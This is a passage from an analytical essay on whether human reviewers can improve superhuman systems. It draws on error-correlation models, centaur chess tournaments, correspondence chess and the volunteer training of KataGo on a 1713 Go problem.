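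They advise making robots err on the side of obedience until the models improve. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) take a similar middle position in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*. They argue that a machine that always complies may be unsafe, but that operators should not have to accept every refusal, because machines are sometimes wrong too.

Chess gives little support to the case for obedience. Its rules define winning completely, so an engine is given the whole aim, and a human order can improve its play only if the ordered move is better than the one the engine would have chosen. The case for obedience is stronger when people know something about the aim that the system was never given.

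### Why shared errors remove the benefit

A reviewer can correct only the errors that they don't make themselves. Return to the system that is wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases, and add a human who would be wrong in 200 of them working alone. If their errors are unrelated, the human is also wrong on 4 of the system's 20 errors and right on the other 16. The general formula, which Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, use in their analysis, is

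P(both wrong) = a × b + ρ × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

Here a and b are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With ρ at 0.14, the human is wrong on about 12 of the system's 20 errors and can correct only about 8. With ρ at about 0.29, the human is wrong on all 20, so choosing more carefully when to override could not help. A correlation of 0.29 is the highest possible here because the system makes so few errors for the two to share, though many researchers would call that value weak.

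Unrelated errors alone are not enough, because the same human would also be wrong on 196 of the 980 cases that the system gets right. Taking the human's side in every disagreement would reduce the number of correct answers from 980 to 800, and tossing a coin each time would give 890, the average of the two. Guo and colleagues show that this averaging is general, so with two members and nothing to indicate which is right, a coin toss can never beat the better one. To improve on the system, the human needs some way to identify the 16 disagreements in which they are right.

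Confidence is one such signal. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) had 145 people and several image-recognition networks sort 4,800 distorted pictures into 16 categories. Combining only the answers of a person and a network gave the right category for 63.6% of the most distorted pictures. Adding each one's confidence and a record of which categories each tended to confuse raised this to 74.8%. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes an experiment in which every AI was right 66% of the time, but some AIs' confidence better separated their right answers from their wrong ones. People working with these AIs were more likely to outperform both the AI and their own unaided answers.

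Steyvers and colleagues also estimated the correlation between the members' underlying judgements. It was about 0.4 between a person and a network, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. This lower correlation explains why a person and a network often did better than two people or two networks, even when one member of the mixed pair was noticeably weaker. But the advantage held only within a fairly narrow range of differences in accuracy. Their model predicts that the range would still be limited even if the human's and the network's judgements were uncorrelated.

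Self-play may help a weaker reviewer, since a program that has never seen a human game is less likely to repeat human mistakes. KataGo's trouble with loops, for example, is not a problem beginners have. But Go players now learn from KataGo and may adopt some of its misjudgements, which would make them worse at catching its errors even as they became stronger players.

People can also lose their independence during the review itself. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) studies people who treat an AI's advice as separate evidence when it partly rests on facts they already know. Suppose a patient has even odds of having a disease, a test multiplies those odds by four, and a doctor's own examination divides them by eight. The correct odds are then 4 to 8, a probability of one in three. An AI that has seen only the test reports that the disease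 is likely. If the doctor counts this report as new evidence, the test enters the calculation twice and the odds become 16 to 8, a probability of two in three.

In their model, the effect of an AI's advice depends on how much of the AI's information the human already has. With little overlap, even a weak AI helps. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the human's decisions worse, and only a stronger one improves them. With high overlap, giving the human advice is never the best arrangement, and the AI should take over the decision once it is good enough. If people never get better at using the advice, letting the AI decide alone eventually becomes the best arrangement at every level of overlap.

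Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found signs of this loss of independence in a study where 416 raters judged 3,957 items, including factual claims, deceptive answers and unsafe actions by AI agents. Groups of three unaided raters were right on 62.5% of the items, and the AI model Sonnet was right on 65.3%. Raters who saw three candidate answers from Sonnet did about as well overall, at 61.7%. But on the items Sonnet got wrong, their accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 36.7% for unaided raters. The comparison is observational, so differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their own judgement before showing them advice, but they did not test this.

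The same study shows how hard it is to benefit even from independent errors. The unaided raters were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the items, so someone who always knew whom to believe would have scored 78.0%. Shi and colleagues tested several rules for choosing between the human and the AI across 260 combinations of data set, confidence signal and pairing. Even with the best rule for each combination, the average result was 0.3 percentage points below that of the better member alone. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports similar difficulties in forecasting, where current models did not meet its conditions on shared errors and prompting them to make different errors had little effect.

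### A simulated team of human and engine

Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, tested in chess whether a chooser could learn which member of a team to trust. They took the idea from centaurs, teams of a human and an engine that did well in tournaments between 2005 and 2008. To play thousands of games, they replaced the human with Maia, a network trained to predict human moves. Their version of Maia was rated about 1900, strong for an amateur. Its partner was Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learned by self-play, as AlphaZero did.

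The team played against Stockfish. If Maia and Leela recommended the same move, the team played it; otherwise, a chooser picked one of their two moves. Neither Maia nor Leela used search, which kept Maia's play humanlike and left Leela far below its full strength. Each team played 1,000 games, taking both colours in each of 500 opening positions, and its score was its average result per game.

The chooser was a neural network that received only the position, without the two recommended moves. Whenever Maia and Leela disagreed during a training game, Shoresh and Loewenstein played the game out twice, once from each recommended move, with the current chooser making all later decisions. The results showed which member was better to trust in that position. They trained a new chooser on these examples and used it in the next round of games.

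In the first experiment, the two members were about equally strong:

| Player or chooser | Score against Stockfish |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.3515 |
| Maia alone | 0.3995 |
| Team, with a stronger version of Stockfish choosing at minimum search depth | 0.4775 |
| Team, with the same Stockfish choosing at its most successful depth | 0.501 |
| Team, with the learned chooser | 0.5435 |
| Team, with a chooser that could simulate the opponent | 0.799 |

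By the Elo formula, the learned chooser's team was nearly 140 points stronger than Leela alone and about 100 points stronger than Maia, the better member in this pairing. This is a large gain for a team that could only play moves its members had suggested. Choosing between the two members at random gave a score between their individual scores, so variety alone did not produce the gain.

The last row of the table is less informative than it looks, because that chooser tried both moves against an exact copy of the opponent and followed the one that led to the better result. No player can do this in a real game, and it would probably improve a team of two ordinary engines as well. Shoresh and Loewenstein also report no comparison team of two self-play networks, so it is hard to tell how much of the learned chooser's gain came from Maia being humanlike and how much from its being different.

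The test in which Leela was the stronger member is more relevant to superhuman systems. Shoresh and Loewenstein kept Maia fixed and replaced Leela with three successively stronger networks, raising Stockfish's strength each time so that Leela alone always scored about 0.5. With the smallest gap between the members, the learned chooser's team had a small but statistically significant advantage over Leela alone, and a strong Stockfish did better still as the chooser. With the two larger gaps, neither chooser improved on Leela. The chooser that could simulate the opponent still found some of Maia's moves worth playing, but it seldom picked them. Maia's useful contributions had become a few important moves among many disagreements, much like the 16 among 212 in the earlier example.

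Chess skill helped the chooser only modestly. The Stockfish chooser, at a search depth of 15, would have scored 0.942 playing the first experiment's games alone. But its extra depth added little to the team's score, and the learned chooser, which had not been taught the rules, did better. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that the expert chooser overestimates its team. It rates each move as if an expert would play the rest of the game, so it may choose a line that Maia and Leela are not good enough to follow up.

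The learned chooser picked up some chess. It gave more weight to pieces than to empty squares, and more to pieces under attack than to safe ones. It seems to have learned which kinds of position suited Maia and which suited Leela. It probably wasn't predicting their preferred moves and judging them, because it gave no special weight to the squares those moves involved.

Those kinds of positions are hard to describe in words. Shoresh and Loewenstein described each position by familiar features, such as the number of legal moves and the share of pieces with a defender, and trained a large network on them to imitate the chooser. The network scored 0.47, well above Maia alone. A simple weighted sum of the same features chose the same member every time and so gained nothing. They infer that a person who knew no chess would probably fail as a chooser, although they tested only programs in the role.

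## What human partners added to chess engines

Shoresh and Loewenstein simulated the human half of their team. Real players have worked with engines in public competitions since 1998. These competitions are probably the longest record of people trying to improve a machine that can outplay them.

Kasparov came up with the idea of pairing players with engines a year after losing to Deep Blue. He wrote in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that the aim was to combine the strengths of human and machine to play better chess than anyone had seen. In June 1998, in León, Spain, he played six games against Veselin Topalov, another leading grandmaster. Each player had an hour per game and a computer running the engine Fritz 5. The match ended 3–3. Kasparov called the format *advanced chess* and remarked that a game was over once either player had a winning position, presumably because the engine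 kept that player from blundering.

Both players had the same equipment, so the match compared the two people and could not show whether either would have beaten Fritz playing alone. Engines were also not yet much stronger than their users. As late as 2003, Kasparov drew two matches against leading programs.

### The freestyle tournaments

*Freestyle chess* offered a better comparison. Entrants could use any help, including engines, books and friends. Between 2005 and 2008, the Playchess server hosted eight large freestyle tournaments, most with $16,000 in prizes. Some entrants let an engine play by itself, so centaurs and lone engines competed in the same field.

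Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was the favourite in the first tournament, but its 16- and 32-processor versions both failed to reach the quarter-finals. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players using computers. A seventh, Dieb Fritz, was an engine running alone on a powerful server. Grandmaster Vladimir Kosyrev, using a weaker machine, knocked it out. In one of their games, Dieb Fritz fixed two of its pawns on squares of the same colour as its bishop, which restricted the bishop. Kosyrev traded pieces until that weakness decided the endgame.

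Around the same time, Hydra also lost two correspondence games to Arno Nickel, a German correspondence grandmaster, and drew a third. Nickel had months to analyse and, as is usual in correspondence chess, could consult other engines.

Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won a 2005 freestyle chess tournament as the team ZackS. Cramton had a US rating of 1685 and Stephen one of just under 1400, which are ordinary club-level ratings. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), they won the final 2½–1½ against grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had computers and a colleague rated above 2600. Four days before their victory, ahead of the semi-finals, ChessBase, the software company that runs Playchess, had concluded that the strongest chess player on the planet was a grandmaster with a computer.

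### What the amateurs did

Cramton and Stephen described their methods in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They used three ordinary computers, running mainly the engines Fritz 8 and Shredder 8. They did much of their work before the games. Stephen had tested one opening in hundreds of practice games between engines, and they used it in the third game of the final.

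On move 7 of that game, Stephen would normally have castled. The team played a different move because they thought Dobrov was more likely to answer it with the line they had studied, and he did. On move 16 they used an idea Stephen had found in a correspondence game. Players gained 15 seconds per move, so by then the team had more time on their clock than at the start, while Dobrov had used several minutes.

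A human reviewer in chess has no private information about the position, as the last section noted, but Cramton and Stephen had information about their opponent that their engines lacked. They knew from a database which openings Dobrov usually played, and they guessed from his slow replies that he was unprepared.

During the games, the human partners decided what the engines should analyse. They picked candidate moves, usually three or fewer, from their own experience or from moves the engines agreed on. Each partner explored different lines, and they compared the engines' evaluations. They had studied how each engine evaluated particular kinds of position, which gave them some basis for choosing between the evaluations. They also believed they could get around the *horizon effect*, in which an engine misevaluates a line because the decisive event lies beyond its search depth.

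ZackS sometimes overrode the engines. On move 23 of the same game, almost every engine rated a quiet pawn move highest, but the team moved their queen to make Dobrov's queen give up a good square. A few moves later, Fritz rated Dobrov's position slightly better. ZackS won, but this is poor evidence that the override helped, because Stephen thought Dobrov might already have been losing by move 18. The team's own choices also hurt them. In the quarter-final they played a bishop move that brought them close to defeat, and in the next game they lost an advantage after arguing over how to press it.

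### Kasparov's claim about process

Kasparov concluded from this tournament that the amateurs' "better process" for working with their computers counted for more than the grandmasters' understanding of chess or the other teams' faster machines. People have often repeated this lesson outside chess.

The result is only weak evidence that ZackS had a better process than its opponents. ZackS won one game of the final and drew three. The team had three computers and two people to share the analysis, and a well-prepared opening that may have decided the crucial game. Nobody published comparable accounts of how the losing teams worked, so the main evidence that their processes were worse is that they lost. Still, ZackS had also finished first in both the qualifier and the main stage, scoring 6 out of 7 and 6½ out of 8. Players of their strength could not have done that by judging positions better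 than grandmasters, so they must have got more out of their engines in some other way, or been very lucky.

Their later results were mixed. ZackS finished 54th of 112 in the main stage of the sixth tournament in June 2007, scoring 4 points from 8 games. ChessBase reported that Cramton reached the final of the eighth tournament under another name.

Engines playing without human help did better as the series went on. They took only one of the eight quarter-final places in 2005, but four of the eight places in the second tournament's final and five of the ten in the sixth's. Nickel (2007), in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, estimated that about half of the sixth tournament's entrants let their engines play automatically. Lone engines therefore had about the same share of the final as of the field, and centaurs had no visible advantage in qualifying. None of the grandmasters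 qualified.

Mission Control, which was the engine Rybka running alone on 32 processors, won that stage, but Vasik Rajlich, who had written Rybka, won the final as a centaur. He probably knew the engine's weaknesses better than almost anyone, which fits Kasparov's point that understanding one's engine matters. Rajlich was also an International Master, the title below grandmaster, and had already won the third tournament.

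A lone engine also depends on human work, because its operator chooses its openings, settings and hardware, even if nobody intervenes during a game. Mission Control's operator, Sujay Jagannathan, had come second to last in the previous final with similar hardware. He attributed his later improvement to better opening preparation, fewer software bugs and luck.

### Does chess skill still matter?

The largest study of centaur players tested whether good chess players also made good partners for engines. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) used data from 2000 to 2017 on 112 people who had played in both ordinary tournaments and centaur or engine tournaments. In engine tournaments, a person selected and tuned the program, which then chose every move.

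In ordinary games, a player rated 183 points higher had about a 22-percentage-point better chance of winning. In centaur games, this advantage almost disappeared. Results there were predicted by a player's record in earlier centaur tournaments, and a typical difference in that record corresponded to a chance of winning about 7.6 percentage points higher. This held after Krakowski and colleagues controlled for the number of centaur games each person had played, so the record probably reflects more than experience. They found no relationship between ordinary chess strength and skill as a centaur.

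This supports a limited version of Kasparov's claim. Some people are consistently better than others at using engines, and they are not necessarily the best chess players. Krakowski and colleagues could not find a single explanation for how people add value in engine tournaments. Differences in equipment may account for part of the effect, since the study controlled for the rating of each player's engine but did not list computer power among its controls. The study also compares centaurs only with other centaurs. Even if every human partner made their engine worse, those who did less damage would still get consistently better results.

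Engines also made the players more alike. When a later version of Stockfish evaluated the moves, unusually bad ones were about 16% as common in centaur games as in ordinary games, and unusually good ones about 42% as common. Draws made up 39% of ordinary games, 54% of centaur games and 77% of engine games.

An engine called Zor won the Ultimate Challenge, a 2017 freestyle tournament with $20,000 in prizes, and the best centaur finished third. A single result, whether this one or the ZackS victory, is little evidence for or against centaurs. But the outcome differed greatly from 2005, when nearly every team that got far had a strong human player.

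### Correspondence chess

Human partners have had the most time to contribute in correspondence chess. Players may have days for each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows them to use engines. Jon Edwards, an American, won the ICCF's 32nd world championship in 2022. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), he describes how people used to beat opponents who had engines and why this has become so difficult.

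In Edwards's first example, a published opening book recommended castling on move 21, which led to an endgame with an extra pawn for White. Each player had one bishop, and the bishops moved on squares of opposite colours. In such endgames the defender can often block the attacker's pawns on squares that the attacker's bishop cannot reach. The engines of the time scored the position in White's favour because of the extra pawn, but the blockade made the game a draw. Edwards instead found a rook move that led to a similar endgame that White could win, with rooks in place of queens. The win was too many moves ahead for the engines to calculate. Edwards played the move against Carlos Cruzado Duenas and won on move 77.

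The second example shows how a person can direct an engine's analysis. In a 2017 game against the Russian correspondence champion Evgeny Lobanov, Edwards played a bishop move on move 12 that seemed to lose a piece. An engine searching to a low depth would reject it, because White's strong reply comes four moves later. Edwards suspected the move was good and used an engine to confirm it. The engine could evaluate the line correctly once it searched deeply enough, but someone had to decide to give an apparent blunder the extra time.

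These are Edwards's own accounts, and winners may overestimate their contribution to a win. But each example identifies a move and a reason the engine would miss it, which makes the examples more persuasive than general talk of human intuition. Anyone with engines from that period could also test them on the same positions.

### The plan against Osipov

In the championship, which began in 2020, Edwards played his most ambitious game against Sergey Osipov. The pawns were mostly locked, so neither side could quickly change the position. Edwards, playing White, wanted to make Osipov advance a pawn on the b-file, near the edge of the board, to b3. Edwards could then move both rooks to the other side of the board and break through.

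Osipov had no reason to advance the pawn. Edwards moved his pieces behind the locked pawns, creating threats on both sides, and took 37 moves to force the pawn from b6 to b5. He believed he could force it one square further, but not within 50 moves. A chess player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, so Edwards had to try something else. The game ended in a draw after 119 moves.

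The plan is a plausible example of something people might still do better than engines. No search can examine every sequence 37 moves deep, but a person can decide where the pawn should go and then look for ways to get it there. Trying the plan probably also risked little, because when an engine rates many quiet moves as almost equal, a player can choose the ones that suit a plan, even if the plan turns out to be wrong. But the game doesn't show that the plan would have won. Edwards never reached the position he was aiming for, and a strong engine might have defended it. An engine playing White alone might also have drawn, with far less effort.

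Edwards won the title with two wins and 14 draws, and neither win demonstrated human insight. One opponent lost through a clerical error, apparently by entering the wrong move. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) reports that the other had apparently defaulted in almost every game he played. The remaining 120 games produced one ordinary win, by Osipov against Thomas Schwetlick.

Edwards thinks neural engines such as Leela and neural-network versions of Stockfish ended the period when players could regularly win by doing better research. He thinks long manoeuvres in locked positions may be the main hope left for human players. As late as 1996, he had won a tournament with nine more wins than losses, but when he ran his old correspondence games through the new engines, he found serious errors in almost all of them.

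### What draws can hide

*Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) reports that by November 2025, about 98% of games in many correspondence tournaments were ending in draws. In one ICCF semi-final, *BdF-75 /SF 1, 75yearsBdF /SF 1*, at least seven players drew all 12 of their games. Three others shared first place with one win each. Their ratings ranged from 2021 to 2483, a 462-point gap that in ordinary chess would give the stronger player an expected score of about 0.93 against the weaker one.

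So many draws leave little room to measure a human contribution. Let d be the share of games that someone wins. If one player wins all of them, that player's average score is

E = ½ + d/2

With 98% draws, a player's expected score is at most 0.51 per game, which corresponds to a lead of about 7 Elo points. In the centaur games that Krakowski and colleagues studied, 46% of games had a winner, so the same calculation allows a lead of up to about 173 points. With 98% draws, even a player who won every decisive game would need about 300 games to show that it wasn't luck. It takes about that many to get six decisive games, and one of two equal players would win all six about 3% of the time.

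The ceiling limits how much better one correspondence player can do than another, but all of them could still do much worse without human help. Two players will draw with each other whether they both overrule a few losing engine moves or both do nothing. ICCF rules require players to decide their own moves, but nobody can tell from a list of draws how many simply play the engine's first choice.

Nickel helped organise a tournament that may reveal smaller differences. It began on 15 November 2025, with 13 players and 78 games, and uses a scoring system devised by Venceslav Rutar, a retired Slovenian physicist. The winner of a game gets 5 points and the loser gets 0. In a draw, a player who finishes with more material gets 3 points and the opponent gets 1. If material is equal, each gets 2. Nickel expected the first results to take months, and none seem to have been published by early December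 2026. If some players do regularly score better, it could be because they adapted to the new scoring faster.

### The comparison nobody has made

People who doubt that humans still contribute can point to the 2017 tournament and to how rare wins have become. Anicker (2025) goes further in *When machines take over*, writing that by 2017 human intervention could only make engines play worse, but the paper studies how chess commentators talk about engines and cites no match to support this. In 2013, the economist Tyler Cowen and others were more cautious, finding it hard to see any major advantage for centaurs over engines alone.

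Kasparov still disagreed in 2017, saying that a centaur with the right operator could outperform the best supercomputers. Edwards's earlier games support the view that people could once improve on an engine's play by directing its search. His game against Osipov suggests that they might still do so in a few locked positions. Humans probably add very little to a modern engine in most games, but nobody has shown that the best human partners add nothing.

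A direct test would match a centaur against a lone engine with the same program, hardware and total computing time. Games would start from unbalanced positions, which engine tournaments already use to avoid too many draws, and each position would be played twice with the colours reversed. The person could choose which lines the centaur analysed, but would get no extra computing time for ideas that failed. A second version could allow human opening preparation, to measure how much of the benefit comes from work done before the game.

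There appears to be no published match of this kind. The closest are Nickel's games with Hydra and Kosyrev's win over Dieb Fritz, but in both the human side used different machines from the engine it beat, and both took place in 2005, more than a decade before neural engines became dominant in competitive chess.

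## Extra training on positions that people choose

The human partner in a centaur team helps the engine in one game but doesn't make it stronger afterwards. People can also improve the program itself by choosing positions for it to practise. They only need to suspect that the program misjudges a position, and don't have to know the right move. The program then plays games against itself from that position, and the rules determine who won each one.

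### Starting positions and hint positions

A training game of Go normally begins on an empty board, but a person can choose a *starting position* with stones already on it. The rest of the training loop stays the same. Suppose the network gives Black a 95% chance of winning a position that White can win with a clever move. If the search finds that move in some of the games that start from this position, White starts winning them. Training then lowers the network's estimate of Black's chances and teaches the policy network to suggest the move.

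Extra training on a position fails if neither copy of the program ever tries the move that people want it to learn. A *hint position* addresses this problem by attaching one suggested move to a starting position. KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets*, the release notes for a set of networks from 2020, explains that the hinted move always receives exploration noise and a deeper search.

That can change a search a great deal. The good move discussed earlier had a policy probability of 0.008%, and after 1,600 visits its bonus was 0.0032k, compared with 0.0133k for the favourite. Random noise would help only if it landed on this move. KataGo's developers estimate that the noise lands on about ten moves per search and gives each a probability of about 2.5%. If a hint guaranteed the move a 2.5% probability, its bonus would rise to 1.0k. If the two moves otherwise looked equally good, the search would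 then try the hinted move about 75 times before going back to the favourite.

If the hinted move keeps giving bad results, the search drops it, so a bad suggestion wastes some computing time, whereas a bad override can lose the game. The reviewer who overrode 50 decisions, only ten of them errors, spoiled 40 correct answers. If that reviewer had sent the same 50 positions for extra training instead, the program would have wasted four-fifths of that training on positions it already handled well, but spent the rest on real weaknesses.

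### A Go problem from 1713

The best-documented case of this kind of training involves a single Go problem, number 120 in *Igo Hatsuyōron*. Inoue Dōsetsu Inseki, the head of one of Japan's Go schools, compiled this collection of 183 problems in 1713 for the school's strongest students. Many players consider number 120 the hardest Go problem ever composed. It starts with 141 stones on the board and Black to play, and the task is to find the result if both sides play the best moves.

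Much of the difficulty comes from a formation called a *hanezeki*. In it, a string of more than a dozen stones has only one liberty left, so the opponent could capture it on the next move. But capturing it at the wrong moment loses a larger race between surrounded groups. Both sides have to keep playing around the string, and some early choices don't matter until 100 moves later.

The professional Fujisawa Hideyuki led a group that studied the problem for 1,000 hours. Three amateurs from Germany and Britain, Thomas Redecker, Joachim Meinhardt and Harry Fearnley, later extended the analysis. By 2019 their best line gave Black a win by 3 points.

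Go programs that were superhuman in ordinary play did very badly on this problem. Redecker's website, Igo Hatsuyōron 120 (2019), gives several reasons. Neural networks have trouble with large capturing races, and they had probably never encountered a hanezeki of this size. The network also stays fixed during a game, so although the search may find in one variation that capturing the string is a mistake, the network will misjudge the string again in the next. The site compares this to a patient who remembers the distant past but cannot form new memories. A person who studies the problem for a week does better because they can apply what they learn from one variation to the next.

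### One week of training

David Wu saw no obvious reason a program could not study the problem too. Redecker, posting as Cassandra (2019), recalled in *KataGo @ Igo Hatsuyoron 120* that Wu emailed to ask for the amateurs' variations as training material, offering possible new insights in return. The amateurs' collection contained more than 18,000 positions.

Wu published the training method on the blog of the trading firm Jane Street. He started from the strongest KataGo network at the time, which was about as strong as ELF OpenGo, and trained it for a week on 28 graphics processors. About 70% of the self-play games started from positions in the problem, and 30% were ordinary games. Wu had begun with an even split but raised the problem's share, partly because games that start on a half-filled board are shorter and so yield less data.

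The ordinary games were meant to preserve KataGo's general ability. A later network shows the risk of leaving them out. Wu trained it for a few months only on 9×9 boards, including many positions that KataGo had misjudged. KataGo's *Extra Networks* describes it as one of the strongest networks for that size but warns that it can no longer evaluate other sizes accurately.

About one in six of the games devoted to problem 120 started from the problem itself. The rest started from positions further along in the human variations, or in lines that the program had favoured during the first few days. Wu wasn't sure that a program could learn the problem at all, and the later positions let it practise each fight without first having to find the moves that led there.

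Because variations branch, choosing these positions evenly from the whole collection would have produced mostly late ones. If every position had two recorded continuations, there would be 1,024 positions after ten moves and about a million after 20, and more than half of the collection would be on the last move, with almost nothing left to decide. Wu therefore made later positions exponentially less likely to be chosen, so that each move number came up about equally often.

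Wu also adjusted *komi*, the points added to White's score to compensate for Black's first move. If Black can win by 3 points and komi is 0, a move that gives up 2 points still wins, so a program that learns from wins and losses learns little about avoiding it. With a komi of 3, the same move loses the game. Wu set komi in each starting position to KataGo's current estimate of a fair value, plus a little random variation. KataGo never received human judgments of any move or position.

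### What the program learned

KataGo first learned how the hanezeki worked. Then, for much of the week, it favoured a complicated line in which Black seemed to win by a large margin. During that time, when playing White, it sometimes avoided the hanezeki in the first ten moves and accepted a more ordinary game that White often lost by 5 to 10 points. Enough games from the right positions eventually exposed the error, without anyone having to point it out. The search found the move that refuted Black's line, and White returned to the main fight.

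The smallest gains came last. Redecker had earlier discovered the *guzumi*, an ugly-looking move that takes about 3 points from White's territory. KataGo strongly recommended it only in the final two days, after working out which of the large groups would live.

By the end, KataGo's analysis agreed with most of the surprising human discoveries, and it had found mistakes or simpler refutations in some side variations. It also found new moves in the main line. One of them, White's move 94, threatens to capture a stone and works only at that point. It cut Black's winning margin from 3 points to 1. With the other new moves, White won by 2 points under the area scoring that KataGo uses, or by 1 under Japanese scoring.

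KataGo's agreement with the amateurs is less independent than it looks, because many of its games began from positions in their variations. This gave it far more practice with the lines they considered important. The new moves are stronger evidence of what self-play added, since they contradicted the human solution and the amateurs could not refute them. Michael Redmond, a professional player, helped with a preliminary analysis of KataGo's variations, and early human study seemed to support the new moves.

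Wu described the run as informal. The network still made large errors in some lines, and in others it needed tens of thousands of visits to settle on the right move. Wu didn't train a second network from the problem's first position alone, so the run doesn't show how much the human variations helped.

### A 1-kyu player finds the errors

Volunteers did most of the work after that first week. Karl Defontaines, a 1-dan amateur, took over the training. *KataGo @ Igo Hatsuyoron 120*, which he wrote as Friday9i, describes an 11-month run on two consumer graphics cards. Defontaines regularly sent new versions of the network to Redecker, who looked for weaknesses and sent back positions that exposed them. KataGo played those positions against itself until it handled them, and Redecker then looked for new weaknesses.

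Redecker's rank is 1 kyu, just below the amateur dan ranks and far below professional strength. He could not have beaten KataGo in an ordinary game, but he had spent years on this problem.

Igo Hatsuyôron 120's *Variations of Our Solution (IIIb)* (2021) describes two of the weaknesses. Meinhardt found a line that led to a triple ko, in which both sides can keep recapturing stones in three places forever, so the game ends without a result. The 2019 network did not avoid it, and neither did its 2020 successor in some variations. Defontaines trained the network further on the position, and by July 2021 it handled that part of the board better.

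Redecker found the other weakness in June 2021, when he noticed that two moves in a corner could be played in the opposite order. KataGo had hardly trained on that order, because the original one was better for White. About half the games in one set of self-play games from the new position contained mistakes, and more search didn't reliably reduce them. Identifying the mistakes was hard work for Redecker, who compared it to the early days of the project, when the amateurs had no program to help them.

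Defontaines added these games to the training material. Redecker judged the next network incomparably better in these variations, though it still made some errors. This is one expert's judgement rather than a measured error rate, but it carries some weight because Redecker had just examined the earlier games closely and reported the remaining errors too.

Redecker was also searching where errors were unusually common. The reviewer in the earlier example had to be about 61 times as likely to object to an error as to a correct choice, because only 2% of the system's decisions were errors. If half the games contain an error, a ratio of 1.25 is enough, although finding the faulty move within a long game is harder than this calculation suggests. Still, Redecker didn't have to understand Go better than KataGo did, only to know which kinds of positions it had rarely trained on.

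In February 2022 Defontaines released a network whose main line runs for 205 moves. White wins by 1 point if White moved first in the game leading to the problem's position, or by 2 points if Black moved first and White had captured a stone. According to Igo Hatsuyôron 120, KataGo converged on this line in less than four months, and seven more months of training did not change it, although Defontaines took several steps to encourage new lines. This stability is good evidence for the result but does not prove it, and according to the site, everyone may have overlooked a crucial move.

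In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that for a time, human and AI analysis together were a little better than either alone. The history supports him, since the amateurs' own solution was wrong by 4 or 5 points if the current one is right, and the trained network made mistakes that Redecker found. Nobody has tested whether KataGo would have corrected those mistakes without him, given enough extra time.

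### A second network as critic

Redecker later trained his own network. Igo Hatsuyôron 120's *The Non-Main-Semeai Solutions* (2026) explains that Defontaines had used hint positions to help KataGo detect its own errors, but Redecker could not get this feature to work, so he had his network play against Defontaines's network instead. A network with a different training history is more likely than an identical copy to find the move that punishes a mistake.

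Redecker organises the games in matches of 16. The networks swap colours and play at four levels of thinking time, with either ordinary search settings or settings that spread the search over more moves. He began with a large network and in 2024 moved to a smaller one, which caught up in about two months by training on the larger network's data. Now and then a game left the main capturing race altogether, which he hadn't planned, and some of these alternatives also seem to give White a 2-point win when both sides play correctly.

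The matches show which lines need more work. According to Redecker (2026), his network had long won 10 to 15 fewer games per match than its opponent in one alternative line, but the two were level after further training. In May 2026 he was still starting and stopping matches on particular variations, so a person still decided what the network practised, even though another program exposed most of its mistakes. He had already said, in the forum thread where Defontaines announced his results under the name Friday9i, that he needed the other network's help to find his own network's mistakes.

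Both networks arrive at the same main line and the same result. Redecker points out that he and Defontaines trained them in completely different ways, which makes the agreement more convincing. But both are KataGo networks, and one was used for years to correct the other, so they may share errors. Their evaluations also still differ in places. Igo Hatsuyôron 120's *News From the Main Semeai World* (2026) describes a White move that Redecker's network rates highly and Defontaines's rates as clearly good for Black. Redecker thinks his network is right because it has explored the line more thoroughly. He can use such disagreements to find positions to examine, but resolving them takes more play or human analysis.

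### Training KataGo for ordinary use

Problem 120 would never come up in an ordinary game, but in 2020 Wu tried the same method on networks meant for ordinary play. During the last 40 days of a 157-day training run, he experimented with using positions from human games and other outside sources as starting or hint positions in 5% to 10% of the training.

One target was the flying dagger, a corner opening sequence named after the Chinese professional Mi Yuting. In *Flying dagger tesujis*, Wu, posting as lightvector (2021), suggested that it might be even more complex than the most notorious older corner openings. He found that some of its lines were very difficult or complete blind spots for programs trained without this extra help. The new networks were supposed to handle it significantly better, but according to the release notes, they might still handle it imperfectly.

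The notes also warn that the new networks might be slightly weaker than the old ones against other KataGo networks, because they may have had to use some of their capacity on shapes that rarely appear in such games. The hope was that they would do better in unfamiliar positions and against other opponents, but nobody had yet tested this.

KataGo's training history gives Elo ratings for these networks, based on tens of thousands of games, mostly among KataGo's own versions. The largest network in the main series was rated 1,687 on day 117, just before the outside positions were added. Its rating stayed about the same over the next month, at 1,698, 1,680 and 1,690. It then rose to 1,919 by day 157, but Wu attributes the large gains to cuts in the learning rate, not to the outside positions.

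The ratings rule out a large loss of strength. They can't be used to measure how much the outside positions slowed the network's progress, because Wu had no parallel run without those positions, and progress had already been slowing in two of the three networks he was rating. The ratings are also a poor measure of the benefit, because if two networks share a blind spot that neither can exploit, repairing it in one of them will hardly affect the results of their games.

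Players still supply positions for this kind of training. In an interview that Lantz published in *go lives*, a Go player describes how people report KataGo's errors on a chat server so that developers can train it on them. KataGo's developers later also used the method to defend against cyclic attacks.

### Chess positions composed to fool computers

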